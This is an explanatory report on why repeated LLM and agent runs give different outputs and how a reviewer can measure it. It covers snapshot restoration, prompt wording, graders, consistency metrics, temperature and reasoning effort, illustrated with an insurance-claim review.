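| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

The gap of 26 runs shrinks to 4 when printed text is ignored. One run exceeded its resource limits, so its end state is unknown. Most of the mismatches came from logins. Each login returns a credential with a random expiry time, and 25 runs failed the strict comparison because the printed credential was different. When Liu and Lu let the recorded code continue anyway, 24 of those 25 runs ended with the right database and verdict.

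The printed text still matters because a live agent, unlike recorded code, reads what its tools print and may react to a changed credential. In the four remaining runs, the printed output and verdict matched, but the phone app's database held different entries, including different password-reset codes.

Even the strictest comparison missed some differences. In one archived run, the agent logged in 20 times and received the same credential each time. A reconstruction that reset the generator reproduced this, while one that used the declared settings produced 20 different credentials. Both passed every check because the run printed only the first credential. Liu and Lu then added a short program that logged out with the latest credential and tried to create a playlist with the first. This worked under the declared settings. In the reconstruction that reset the generator, the app refused because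 the two credentials were the same, so logging out had cancelled both.

This matters for anyone who restores a run to change something and continue, because a reconstruction may be good enough to confirm the original verdict but wrong for the next action. These results come from one old version of one simulated environment, and a trial of 12 cases in another benchmark found no such discrepancies. How common the problem is elsewhere is unknown.

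### Copies that agree with each other and not with the original

One way to test a snapshot of an agent run is to restore it several times and check whether the copies behave alike. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show how this test can fail. In their environment, tools failed at random, at a rate of either 5% or 20%. They took snapshots at 24 points partway through tasks, and a fixed script continued the task from each point with no model involved. Every restored snapshot was byte-for-byte identical to the saved one.

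Each snapshot was restored five times with the same seed as the live run. The five copies agreed with one another at all 24 points, but they differed from what the live run did next at 9 of the 24 points, and at 20 when the failure rate was higher.

The cause was that the snapshot did not include the live run's position in the sequence of random numbers fixed by the seed. If the live run had used 40 numbers by the time of the snapshot, number 41 would determine whether its next tool call succeeded, but each restored copy would start again from number 1. All five copies had the same error, so they agreed perfectly with one another. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position with the snapshot, the restored runs matched the live run at all 24 points. Re-executing the recorded steps from the beginning also worked, because it used up the same random numbers.

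Agreement among copies can show only that restoring is repeatable. Anything the snapshot leaves out is missing from every copy, just as the deleted tool calls in Khatchadourian's test were missing from every record. To find out whether the restored state is correct, the reviewer has to compare it with the rest of the original run or with a run rebuilt from the start, since neither passed through the snapshot.

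The script retried each failed call until it succeeded, so the final grade was the same in every condition and would not have revealed the fault either. A real agent might respond to an extra failure by trying another tool, but the experiment did not measure that.

An exact match is not always the right standard, because if the original agent ran at a temperature of 1 on a hosted model, even a perfect restoration will produce different text. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent three recorded requests to a hosted model with the same seed, and none of the four calls they could compare reproduced its earlier output, whereas all 34 calls on a server they controlled did. For hosted models, they propose comparing distributions instead. The reviewer would run many unedited continuations from the restored state and check that a stated measure, such as the share of refusals, stays within a preset margin of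 the original system's. They consider such a fidelity check necessary before blaming a particular step for an agent's failure. It is just as necessary in replays of deployed traffic, where the original environment is harder to recover.

### What to record as baseline variation

For the insurance claim, a useful record of the baseline would contain:

- the number of unchanged replays and when they ran;
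- how many recommended refusal, payment or something else, with errors and unreadable outputs counted separately;
- how often the stated reason changed while the recommendation stayed the same;
- the point at which the texts first diverged, and the token probabilities there if the provider returns them;
- the settings requested and the settings that reached the model;
- for an agent, what the replay restored and how often unedited continuations matched the original run.

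The time of each replay belongs in the record because load is one cause of the variation. Twenty replays sent in one burst at night may all run under similar conditions and understate how much outputs vary on a busy Monday morning. Spreading the replays over several days gives a more representative measure, provided the model version stays the same.

If the system recommended payment 14% of the time, twenty independent replays would still all give refusals about one time in twenty. Comparing two versions of a system takes even more runs, especially when the difference is small. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues of coding agents on 500 tasks, in which detecting an improvement of 2 percentage points took about 9 runs of the whole set and detecting 1 point took about 36. Many published comparisons use only one run. *When Agents Disagree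 With Themselves* (2026) reports that using a single run per question changed the ranking of four models 29.3% of the time.

The reviewer also has to decide which differences count. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that a controlled business process needs only the properties it depends on to stay the same, not the whole text. For the insurer, those would be the recommendation, the exclusion cited and the figures. This standard is sensible, and most of the 790 changed texts in the Detent experiment would count as harmless under it. But the insurer has to list the right properties. If the summary sometimes omits that the householder was in hospital, a comparison of recommendations alone will miss something that a human decision-maker would want to know.

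### The case against one fixed output

Thinking Machines Lab treats varying output as a bug that engineers should fix. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) reject eliminating this variation as a general aim. They argue that a language model defines a probability for every possible output, and that forcing it to return one text per prompt hides the other possibilities. A single run at temperature zero may miss rare but harmful outputs, leading a tester to wrongly call the model safe. They prefer systems with a stable distribution of outputs and a stable meaning, even if the wording varies. They accept exact repetition for debugging and for checking that an update has broken nothing.

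In the insurance case, for example, suppose the model gives "refuse" a probability of 51% and "pay" 49% at the word where the recommendation appears. A batch-invariant server at temperature zero will return "refuse" in all twenty replays. The reviewer would record a baseline variation of zero and might think the recommendation was firm, even though the model was almost evenly split. A harmless rewording could then change the recommendation to "pay", and the wording would seem to have a large effect.

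Their experiments are less convincing than this argument. Joshi and colleagues compared 17 models on four language tasks, using the original questions and reworded versions. They report that sampling made models more robust. Claude, for example, kept 85% to 91% of its original accuracy with sampling and 79% to 82% at temperature zero. But the sampled result was a majority vote over ten answers, while the temperature-zero result was a single answer, so voting may account for much of the gain. The comparison is weak evidence on whether a server should give repeatable results, since one can also take a vote over answers from a server that does.

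The two aims are compatible, because removing the rounding noise does not require a temperature of zero. Xin and colleagues generated 512 answers at a temperature of 1 on their batch-invariant server, recording the seed for each. When they reran the requests alongside different ones, every answer matched its original. An insurer could likewise generate twenty summaries with recorded seeds. The reviewer would see how the recommendations split, and a second reviewer with the same server and settings could regenerate the same twenty summaries and check the count.

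## Experiments that change the wording, format or input

Early studies of prompt sensitivity reported very large effects. Sclar and colleagues (2024) changed separators, capitalization and spacing without changing what the prompts meant, and accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) paraphrased the instructions for 39 tasks, gave them to 20 models, and found that the models' ranking changed with the wording. Sadrieh (2026) reviews both studies in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis from the University of Potsdam. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested in the two studies.

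A later experiment changed only the character that separates the examples in a prompt. Many tests put a few solved examples before the question to show what an answer should look like. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 separators, including commas, hash signs and exclamation marks, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with subjects from history to mathematics. The gap between the best and worst separator was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. The choice of separator could put any of the three models in first place.

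OpenAI's GPT-4o did even worse on this measure, scoring 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", a gap of 45.6 points. Su and colleagues give a mean of 69.3% and a standard deviation of 8.8 points across the separators, which implies that the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. Without it, the standard deviation would be a little under 6 points. Most separators therefore mattered far less than the range suggests, but a developer who happened to choose a question mark would have got a badly misleading score.

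Naming the separator in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score by 14.2 points. Using a larger model did not reduce the separator's effect. On a test of common-sense questions, scores varied by 40 points across separators for Llama-3.1-70B and by 29.1 points for the 8B version.

A score of 33% on four-option questions is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The model may have answered wrongly, or it may have answered correctly in a form that the scoring software could not read, and the total score would be the same in both cases.

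### Wrong answers and unreadable answers

Suppose the reviewer counts refusals with software that searches each summary for the word "refuse". The model might write "refuse the claim" in response to one wording of the request and "decline the claim" in response to another. The reviewer would then find a large effect of wording, although the recommendation never changed.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported prompt sensitivity arose in this way. They tested seven models on six sets of questions with 12 templates each (fixed wording with a gap for the question) and compared two ways of scoring. For multiple-choice questions, the older method uses only the probabilities the model assigns to the options, and for open questions it extracts and matches text by fixed rules. The alternative used a model grader, a language model that scores another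 model's output, to check whether each response matched the correct answer. The grader was given the question, the correct answer and the response.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template when scored the older way, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the grader, the standard deviation was half a percentage point. The average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates also rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time.

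Fixed rules can work if they recognise different forms of the same answer. On a set of mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used rules that matched equivalent expressions, and the rankings were almost as stable as with the grader. The reviewer therefore needs a method that recognises every way of recommending refusal, which doesn't necessarily have to be a second language model. For 40 short summaries, she could simply read them.

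Hua and colleagues also asked people to grade the answers one model gave under all 12 templates to 300 questions, 50 from each of the six sets. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect. This share was 88% for short factual questions and 52% for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

Even with people doing the grading, 27% of questions got a correct answer under some templates and an incorrect one under others, so rigid scoring can't explain those differences. Hua and colleagues, though, take the same result as evidence that templates have little effect.

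The 27% is less alarming than it looks, partly because 12 templates give each answer many chances to change. If a model had a 97.4% chance of answering any question correctly, whatever the template, its 12 answers to a question would still include both right and wrong ones about 27% of the time. Some of the changes may also be baseline variation. Hua and colleagues always took the highest-scoring token and assumed the outputs were deterministic, but the 80 versions of the Feynman text show that this assumption is unsafe on a busy server.

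### Typos, padding and paraphrases

Meta researchers reached a more pessimistic conclusion in October 2026. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests in four ways:

- They changed individual words, by adding typos or spaces, splitting or merging words, or deleting short words such as "of".
- They padded the prompt with five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end.
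- They added material such as a persona or an emotional appeal.
- They had a language model paraphrase the question.

The table gives the accuracy lost under the worst change of each kind, in percentage points averaged over the six tests.

| Model | Words | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
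| Qwen3-32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

The paper's headline loss of about 21% comes from the padding results for Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model tested. Putting quotation marks around the prompt cut that model's accuracy from 43.48% to 21.87%. The largest losses for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, were less than half that size. The typo test also added more typos than most people make, since its default setting gave each word a 50% chance of containing one.

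Some of the drop in score probably comes, again, from answers the software could not read. Romanou and colleagues told the models to put the chosen letter inside a fixed tag, and their software read only what was in the tag. When the prompt also contained solved examples, padding with quotation marks lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score to 10.67%. Guessing would score 25% with four options and 20% with five, so a score that low suggests many answers were missing or outside the tag.

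An unreadable answer might still be a real failure for the insurer. In one test, models wrote code from a description containing split words and copied the splits into the code. A variable called "number" became "numbe r", so the program could not run even though its logic was right. If the insurer's software can't find a decision in the summary, the claim also goes wrong, but the cause is different and usually easier to fix.

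The two studies agree more about paraphrases than their titles suggest. Most models in *Brittlebench* lost less than 1.2 points when questions were paraphrased, and some gained. GPT-5 was the exception, losing at least 3.5 points under every change except padding. Romanou and colleagues caution that the language model that wrote their paraphrases may have made the questions more uniform and therefore easier. Claims handlers in a hurry would reword requests less neatly than the model did.

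Romanou and colleagues ran each version of each question only once, so their figures include baseline variation. For most open models, they attribute about half of the variance in correctness to the changes in the prompt, but they describe this share as an upper limit for the same reason.

### Graders have prompts too

A model grader also runs on a prompt, and its verdict can depend on that prompt's wording. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) present this as the question that Hua and colleagues left open. They tested 25 graders on 880 items from four tasks: deciding whether a statement is true, rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, choosing the more relevant of two passages, and choosing the better of two responses. One pair of instructions was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?"

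Their design separates prompt sensitivity from baseline variation. Each grader judged each item four times, twice with wording A and twice with wording B. Bellibatlu and colleagues then calculated

cost of rewording = agreement between A and B − agreement between identical prompts

A negative result means that rewording the prompt changed more verdicts than repeating it did. For example, Claude Haiku gave the same coherence rating 99.8% of the time when the prompt was identical and 79.2% when the wording differed, a difference of −20.6 percentage points.

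Averaged over graders, the loss was 18.1 points for coherence, 5.7 for truth, 4.5 for the better response and 3.4 for relevance. After allowing for similarities between models from the same vendor, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that only the losses for coherence and truth clearly exceeded 2 points, the smallest effect they considered important in practice. They chose this threshold after seeing the first grader's results. Much of the coherence effect comes from the five-point scale, which offers more neighbouring ratings to move to. Merging the ratings into "high" and "low" reduced the coherence loss to 7.4 points.

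Subtracting the agreement between reworded prompts from the agreement between identical prompts can mislead when a grader is noisy. The coherence ratings from one set-up of DeepSeek V4 Flash matched 63.0% of the time when the prompt was identical and 62.8% when the wording differed. The difference was only 0.2 percentage points because the ratings were already so unstable that rewording had little agreement left to remove. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues draw no conclusions from results where agreement between identical prompts is below 90%.

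The same thing happened when Claude Haiku 4.5 ran inside agent software that submitted items in batches. On coherence, its agreement with itself fell to 68.4%, and the apparent loss from rewording shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points. A reviewer who reports that rewording made little difference beyond the baseline should therefore also report the baseline.

These results don't overturn the finding about rigid scoring. The graders in *Flaw or Artifact?* only had to check whether a response matched the correct answer they were given, which is easier than rating coherence or deciding whether a statement is true. Their verdicts also agreed closely with people's, and a second grader gave nearly the same results. *JudgeSense* is more relevant if the insurer uses a grader for open-ended judgements, such as how fair or clear a summary is. It included no OpenAI models, so how much those vary is unknown.

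### How a stable average can hide unstable answers

Gemma-2's results on ARC-Challenge show how both sides can be right. Its average accuracy varied by only half a percentage point across the 12 templates. Yet in the human-graded sample, the answers to 7 of 50 questions switched between correct and incorrect at least once. The changes in each direction roughly cancelled out, as they did when server load changed answers without changing accuracy.

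Suppose two wordings of the insurer's request each lead to the right recommendation on 90 of 100 claims. If both fail on the same ten claims, the choice of wording makes no difference. But if each fails on ten entirely different claims, 20 householders get a decision that depends on the wording, even though accuracy is still 90% for each.

Statisticians call the second pattern an interaction. It differs from a template effect, where one wording is better overall, and from an example effect, where some claims are harder under any wording. Sadrieh found that, across four language models, the interaction between template and example accounted for 54% of per-example variability on average, and for more than 70% on two of the language tasks. A template was rarely the best or the worst for every example.

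This limits what a developer can achieve by searching for the best prompt, because the prompt that does best on average will usually still do worse than others on some cases. It also limits what the reviewer can conclude when a vendor says that accuracy is stable across prompts. She is checking one claim, and she can only find out whether its recommendation depends on the wording by replaying that claim with several wordings.

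Training can make a model less sensitive to wording. Sadrieh found that when a model trains on several phrasings of one task, at least two phrasings push in opposite directions for 57% of the model's adjustable weights. Two methods that resolve these conflicts nearly halved the per-example variance in models where training adjusted all the weights, with little loss of accuracy. Other training methods raised accuracy but didn't reliably make individual answers more stable.

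### Right at least once and right every time

Two evaluation measures treat repeated runs very differently. In both, a model answers the same prompt n times and gets c answers right. Evaluators then imagine drawing k of those n answers at random, without replacement.

- pass@k is the probability that at least one of the k answers is right.
- pass^k is the probability that all k are right.

Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, and taking it as zero when b is larger than a, the formulas are

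pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose a model is right in five runs out of six, and k is 4. Any four of the six answers must include a right one, so pass@4 = 1. There are 15 ways to choose four answers from six, and only five of them avoid the wrong one, so pass^4 = 5/15 = 1/3. The same record thus gives a perfect score on one measure and a poor one on the other. (If the model's true success rate were exactly five in six, four fresh runs would all succeed 48% of the time. The formula gives a lower value for this one record, but it is correct on average over many sets of six runs.)

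The right measure depends on how the answers are used. Pass@4 suits a programmer who can test four proposed fixes and keep the one that works. An insurer that sends out every recommendation needs something closer to pass^k.

In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google applied both measures to tasks that people find easy. The test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has an original prompt and three variants that change the names, the order of clauses or the visual layout. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

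Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models six times on every prompt, with no tools and with the providers' default sampling settings. To score a family of four prompts, they multiplied the prompts' pass^4 values, which gives the probability that all 16 draws, four per prompt, are right. Under this strict standard, a single wrong answer among a family's 24 runs cuts its score from 1 to 1/3.

The table shows results for the top five models and three others, each at the highest reasoning effort tested.

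| Model | Right on a single try | All 4 draws right on one prompt | All 16 draws right in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
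| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they got all 16 draws right in an average of 85.8% of families. Every model got at least one of the 16 right in 98.5% to 100% of families, so the models could nearly always do some version of the task. Requiring all 16 to be right also widened the differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 had to be right. A few points of that gap come from refusals, which Kelly and colleagues counted as failures.

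GPT-6.2 Astra's score hardly fell when it had to answer a prompt correctly four times instead of once, because its errors were concentrated in a few prompts that it got wrong nearly every time. If the errors had been scattered at random, its 97.8% success rate would have given 16 right answers in a row only about 70% of the time, but the actual figure was 92.4%. Twenty unchanged replays of one of those prompts would give twenty matching wrong answers, so agreement between replays doesn't show that an answer is right. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs and half from prompts that it failed only sometimes.

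Trying a close variant of a prompt often revealed failures that repeating the same prompt did not. Within a family of four similar prompts, failing one barely predicted failing the others. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one prompt, and all six runs were correct on each of the other three.

However, some variants were harder than others. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong runs out of 108. The other three prompts produced 11 wrong runs in total. The variants also don't always have the same correct answer. The family score therefore combines sensitivity to wording with real differences between the inputs.

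### What extra reasoning changed

More reasoning mainly improved consistency, since the models could already solve nearly every family at least once. The share of families with all 16 draws right rose from 63.1% at low effort to 80.5% at high effort for Gemini 4 Carbon, and from 35.3% at low effort to 67.6% at maximum effort for Claude Sonnet 5.5. But Gemini 4 Neon scored about the same at both effort levels. Models also differed widely, even within one company's range.

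The type of task mattered more. For Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort raised the family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. A model grader classified 73% of all wrong answers as errors of visual perception, most commonly miscounting objects and misjudging a position or direction. If the insurer's model misreads a photograph of the damaged ceiling, more reasoning may just build on the wrong observation.

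In a smaller experiment, Romanou and colleagues also found that reasoning step by step before answering made Claude Opus 4.5 slightly more robust to typos, extra spaces or missing words in questions. The model made fewer errors overall, but the accuracy it lost to these changes fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

### How hard the test was meant to be

These percentages don't estimate how often the models fail on everyday requests, because Kelly and colleagues chose prompts that had caused failures. They kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, and a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it. Most of the 18 tested models came out after the prompts were written, but the selection was not fully independent of them, because the researchers used outputs from some of them in the final quality check and in choosing which variant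 to drop from each family. A test built from ordinary requests would probably give higher scores.

Kelly and colleagues kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved its original prompt. On those prompts, people answered correctly 90.8% of the time. Each person had one attempt and saw none of the variants, so the study has no human figure to compare with the 85.8%. The top models were more accurate than the average person on a single try.

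The gap between the measures is the most useful result for the reviewer. A vendor that reports 97% accuracy on a single try may have a system that is always wrong on the same 3% of cases, or one that is wrong on 3% of runs for every case. Replaying requests unchanged would quickly reveal the second problem but would not reveal the first.

### Changing the input

Some changes to the material the model has to judge should not affect its answer, such as reordering the options in a multiple-choice question. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) cites a study by Guan and colleagues in which reordering the options reduced GPT-4's accuracy by about 2.8%.

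Order can also distort a measurement of consistency. In an early version of *JudgeSense*, which Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew, the correct response always came first, so a grader that always chose the first response would have looked perfectly accurate and consistent. The current version presents each pair in both orders, so the same grader would be right only half the time. The reviewer can do the same with the insurance file by putting the plumber's report before the policy in half of the replays.

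A second kind of change adds irrelevant details. Alkaeed's review includes a test by Bolton and colleagues that added distracting sentences to clinical questions. Performance fell by 20% for Llama-2-7B and 38% for a Mistral model, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more stable. In the *Brittlebench* experiments, adding a persona lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 14.78 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by less than one. The stronger models were less affected in both studies, but none of these models is current, and answers to individual cases can change even when the average loss is small.

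Alkaeed's own study tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and several models trained on medical text, using medical exam questions in which terms had been replaced with synonyms or sentences restructured. The models usually tolerated simple synonyms and paraphrases. They failed more often when the sentence structure changed or when the context was misleading.

In one worked example, a 72-year-old smoker has a productive cough, shortness of breath and a barrel chest. The original prompt produced the correct diagnosis, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, in the requested format. A version with synonyms produced the same diagnosis but not in that format, and a version with a restructured sentence produced a diagnosis of fluid in the lungs. BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, was 0.97, 0.75 and 0.67 for the three responses. Such scores are a poor substitute for reading the answer. Here, the second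 response scored much lower than the first, although its diagnosis was just as correct. However, its stated reason was a "known history" of the disease, which the original case description does not mention.

A single example can't show how often this happens, and not all of the synonyms were sound. Alkaeed pairs "fever" with "pyrexia", which is fine, but also replaces "auscultation", the act of listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument. If the answer changes after a swap like that, the changed meaning may be the reason. Romanou and colleagues took more care. Their grader checked 2,400 of the riskiest altered questions and found only five that had lost essential information, for instance because the change had damaged a phrase such as "greater than". Before the reviewer runs each reworded request, someone who knows insurance should likewise compare it with the original.

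Models can also react too little to a change in the input. In 8% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, the model answered the familiar version of a question and missed the detail that made this one different, or it accepted a false premise. For instance, it gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after the researchers had changed a key condition. Similarly, if most claims that mention a burst pipe and an empty house are refused, an insurance model may recommend refusal for the edited file without taking into account that the house stood empty for 12 days.

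### A proposed mechanism

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) try to explain why two prompts with the same meaning can lead to different outputs by examining the model's layers, the successive stages of computation between the prompt and the next token. At each layer, the model represents the prompt as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and p₀ and p₁ the probabilities the model then gives to a particular next token.

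If the two states are close, a standard approximation from calculus gives

log p₁ − log p₀ ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

where g, the gradient, measures how strongly the log probability responds to small changes in each number in the hidden state. It follows that

|log p₁ − log p₀| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

to the same approximation, where the double bars stand for length. The difference in output can be no larger than the strength of the response times the distance between the states. If the gradient had a length of 0.01 and the states were 70 apart, for example, the limit would be 0.7, which would allow one probability to be about twice the other.

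In the language models Liu and Chu examined, prompts with the same meaning moved further apart as the models processed them. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from nearly zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient became smaller, but not enough to compensate, so the limit on the difference in output became looser. An image classifier they examined, by contrast, brought pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its stages.

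This explanation fits the *Brittlebench* results. Liu and Chu found that typos moved the hidden state furthest, changes to spacing and punctuation less, and paraphrases least. They suggest that typos do the most damage because they break familiar words into unfamiliar tokens, whereas a paraphrase that changes a few words leaves most tokens unchanged.

This explanation is still only partial. A loose limit permits different outputs without causing them, and the approximation is reliable only when the two states are close together. To test whether the distance between the states is a cause, Liu and Chu forced them to be identical at a chosen layer, and prompt sensitivity fell. But almost any theory would predict this, since removing the difference partway through leaves less of it to affect the output. They ran these tests on 11 models with at most 4 billion parameters, some dating from 2019,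 so it is unclear whether much larger models also move equivalent prompts apart.

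## Experiments that change the temperature, reasoning effort or model

A reviewer who replays the insurance claim at a temperature of 0 instead of 1 changes only how the software picks each token from the model's scores. Changing the reasoning effort has a wider effect because it changes how much the model writes before it reaches a recommendation. Using a different model replaces the scores.

### How temperature affects accuracy

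In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how often a model solves the same question at different temperatures. They gave programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions to four open models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. For each question, they typically sampled 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, up to 4.2.

Nearly every question followed one of two patterns. Either the model was always right at temperature zero and became less reliable as the temperature rose, or it was always wrong at zero, improved up to some positive temperature, and then got worse. If rounding differences are removed, a model at temperature zero always gives the same answer to a question, so its success rate can only be 0% or 100%, while at very high temperatures it produces nonsense.

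Many of the easier questions that a model got wrong at temperature zero had their peak accuracy just above zero, so the added randomness of a slightly higher temperature would often produce the right answer on replay. An insurer that sets the temperature to zero to make its recommendations repeatable may therefore get the same wrong recommendation each time it replays some requests.

The best temperature varied by question, and the range of good temperatures was narrower for harder questions. The best possible mix of temperatures was only about 10% better than any one fixed temperature, and a single temperature tuned to the number of attempts achieved much of that gain. Orly and colleagues scored the models with pass@k, which rewards variety, so an insurer that sends out the model's first recommendation would not see this gain.

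Changing the temperature often has little effect on average accuracy. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 for four open models on 1,094 questions. The share of questions with complete recall changed by at most 0.46 percentage points, and the models' ranking stayed the same. As with server load and prompt templates, individual answers may change even when the average is stable.

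Temperature can also affect the format more than the content. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), models gave numerical ratings for people from Chile, Mexico and the United States. The ratings stayed largely the same at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0, but at higher temperatures the models more often ignored the required template and added irrelevant text. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), which simulated survey respondents, reports that low temperatures made the answers too uniform and high ones produced more invalid answers. The study settled on 0.9 as a compromise.

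Temperature has a larger effect when variety is the aim, but the effect depends on the prompt. *Stable LLM Ensemble* (2025) combined several outputs into one answer and scored the result with F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. When the prompts contained representative examples, raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.5 increased F1 from 0.557 to 0.636. With randomly chosen examples, F1 fell slightly, from 0.596 to 0.591. Changing the language a model thinks in can also produce variety. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), answers became more diverse as the temperature rose, but thinking in a mixture of languages at a temperature of 1.0 gave about as much diversity as thinking in English at 2.0.

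Lowering the temperature doesn't necessarily make test scores more repeatable. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) repeated tests at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7 using several reasoning strategies, such as searching through alternative solutions. Total scores varied about as much at 0 as at 0.7. Some of these strategies also make random choices, and the hosted model may have varied even at temperature zero, so sampling may still matter. On one number puzzle, scores became higher and more stable when an exact check replaced the strategies' own way of judging intermediate steps.

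Top-p can rule out an outcome. In the customer-support example from Hydari and Iqbal, the system denies the request about once in fifty runs at a temperature of 1. The other three actions have a combined probability of 0.981, so with top-p at 0.95 the system would never deny the request. A reviewer looking for rare but harmful outputs should leave top-p at 1 if possible.

### Models with a fixed temperature

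Like Claude Opus 5, some other recent models don't let the reviewer change the temperature. Anthropic tells developers to omit temperature and top-p from requests to Claude Fable 5.2, though the model still offers five effort levels. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page says the temperature for that previous version must be 1.0 or unset. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano rejected a temperature of 0.1 and accepted only 1, according to an error message a developer posted in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*.

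Other services give no such error. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that for this model the sampling settings "will be ignored", so 20 replays at temperature 0 and 20 at temperature 1 would be 40 unchanged replays. The reviewer can test the setting first with a request that has many possible answers, such as inventing a name for a café. If the names vary as much at 0 as at 1, the setting probably has no effect.

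She can still replay the claim many times at the provider's default and count how often each recommendation appears. This estimates how the recommendations split under the settings the insurer uses, which is usually what she needs to know. An open-weight model would let her set the temperature, but the results would describe that model and not the insurer's.

### Reasoning effort

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models at each of their effort levels on the same tasks. The tasks were mathematics problems, science questions, and two sets of agent tasks involving a computer terminal or a code repository.

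Models often solved more tasks in total at higher effort, but they also failed some that they had solved at lower effort. When Inkling, an open-weight model, went from low to medium effort on the science questions, it solved 16 more overall but failed all four attempts at five questions it had solved before. GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 terminal tasks at high effort and 73 at the next level up, where it failed eight tasks it had previously solved and solved five it had previously failed.

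Each agent task ran only once per effort level, so the eight losses aren't proof that more effort did harm. In a separate test with four runs per task, such reversals were about as common as expected by chance.

*BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a model whose repeated outputs were byte-identical at both effort levels tested. It solved 111 of 400 visual puzzles at minimum effort and 118 at standard effort, which cost three times as much. The difference must come from the setting rather than from variation between runs, though it might be larger or smaller on another 400 puzzles.

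Results can also be much worse at higher reasoning effort. *CaveBench* (2026) tested two models on the same 200 six-step questions about images of physical mechanisms. At high effort, Sol's score rose from 59.5% to 74.0%, while Gemini's fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. *CaveBench* suggests that a model may notice more details at higher effort but misread them and reason from the mistakes. The reviewer can't assume that a replay at maximum effort gives the more reliable recommendation.

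It is also unclear how much higher reasoning effort improves consistency. In *Humanity's First Exam*, higher effort made most but not all of the models compared more consistent. But when Potatmitis and colleagues ran three models ten times at each effort level, they found no reliable gain in score and no reduction in variation between runs. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of variation, so they could have missed a modest improvement in consistency.

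The extra cost of higher reasoning effort is much easier to measure. Sun and colleagues found that the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest on tasks that a model solved at every level. For GPT-5.6-sol on the repository tasks, the average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. The agent made about twice as many model calls, and each call reprocessed the growing history. Turning reasoning off could also raise the cost. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 calls on one set of tasks, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much.

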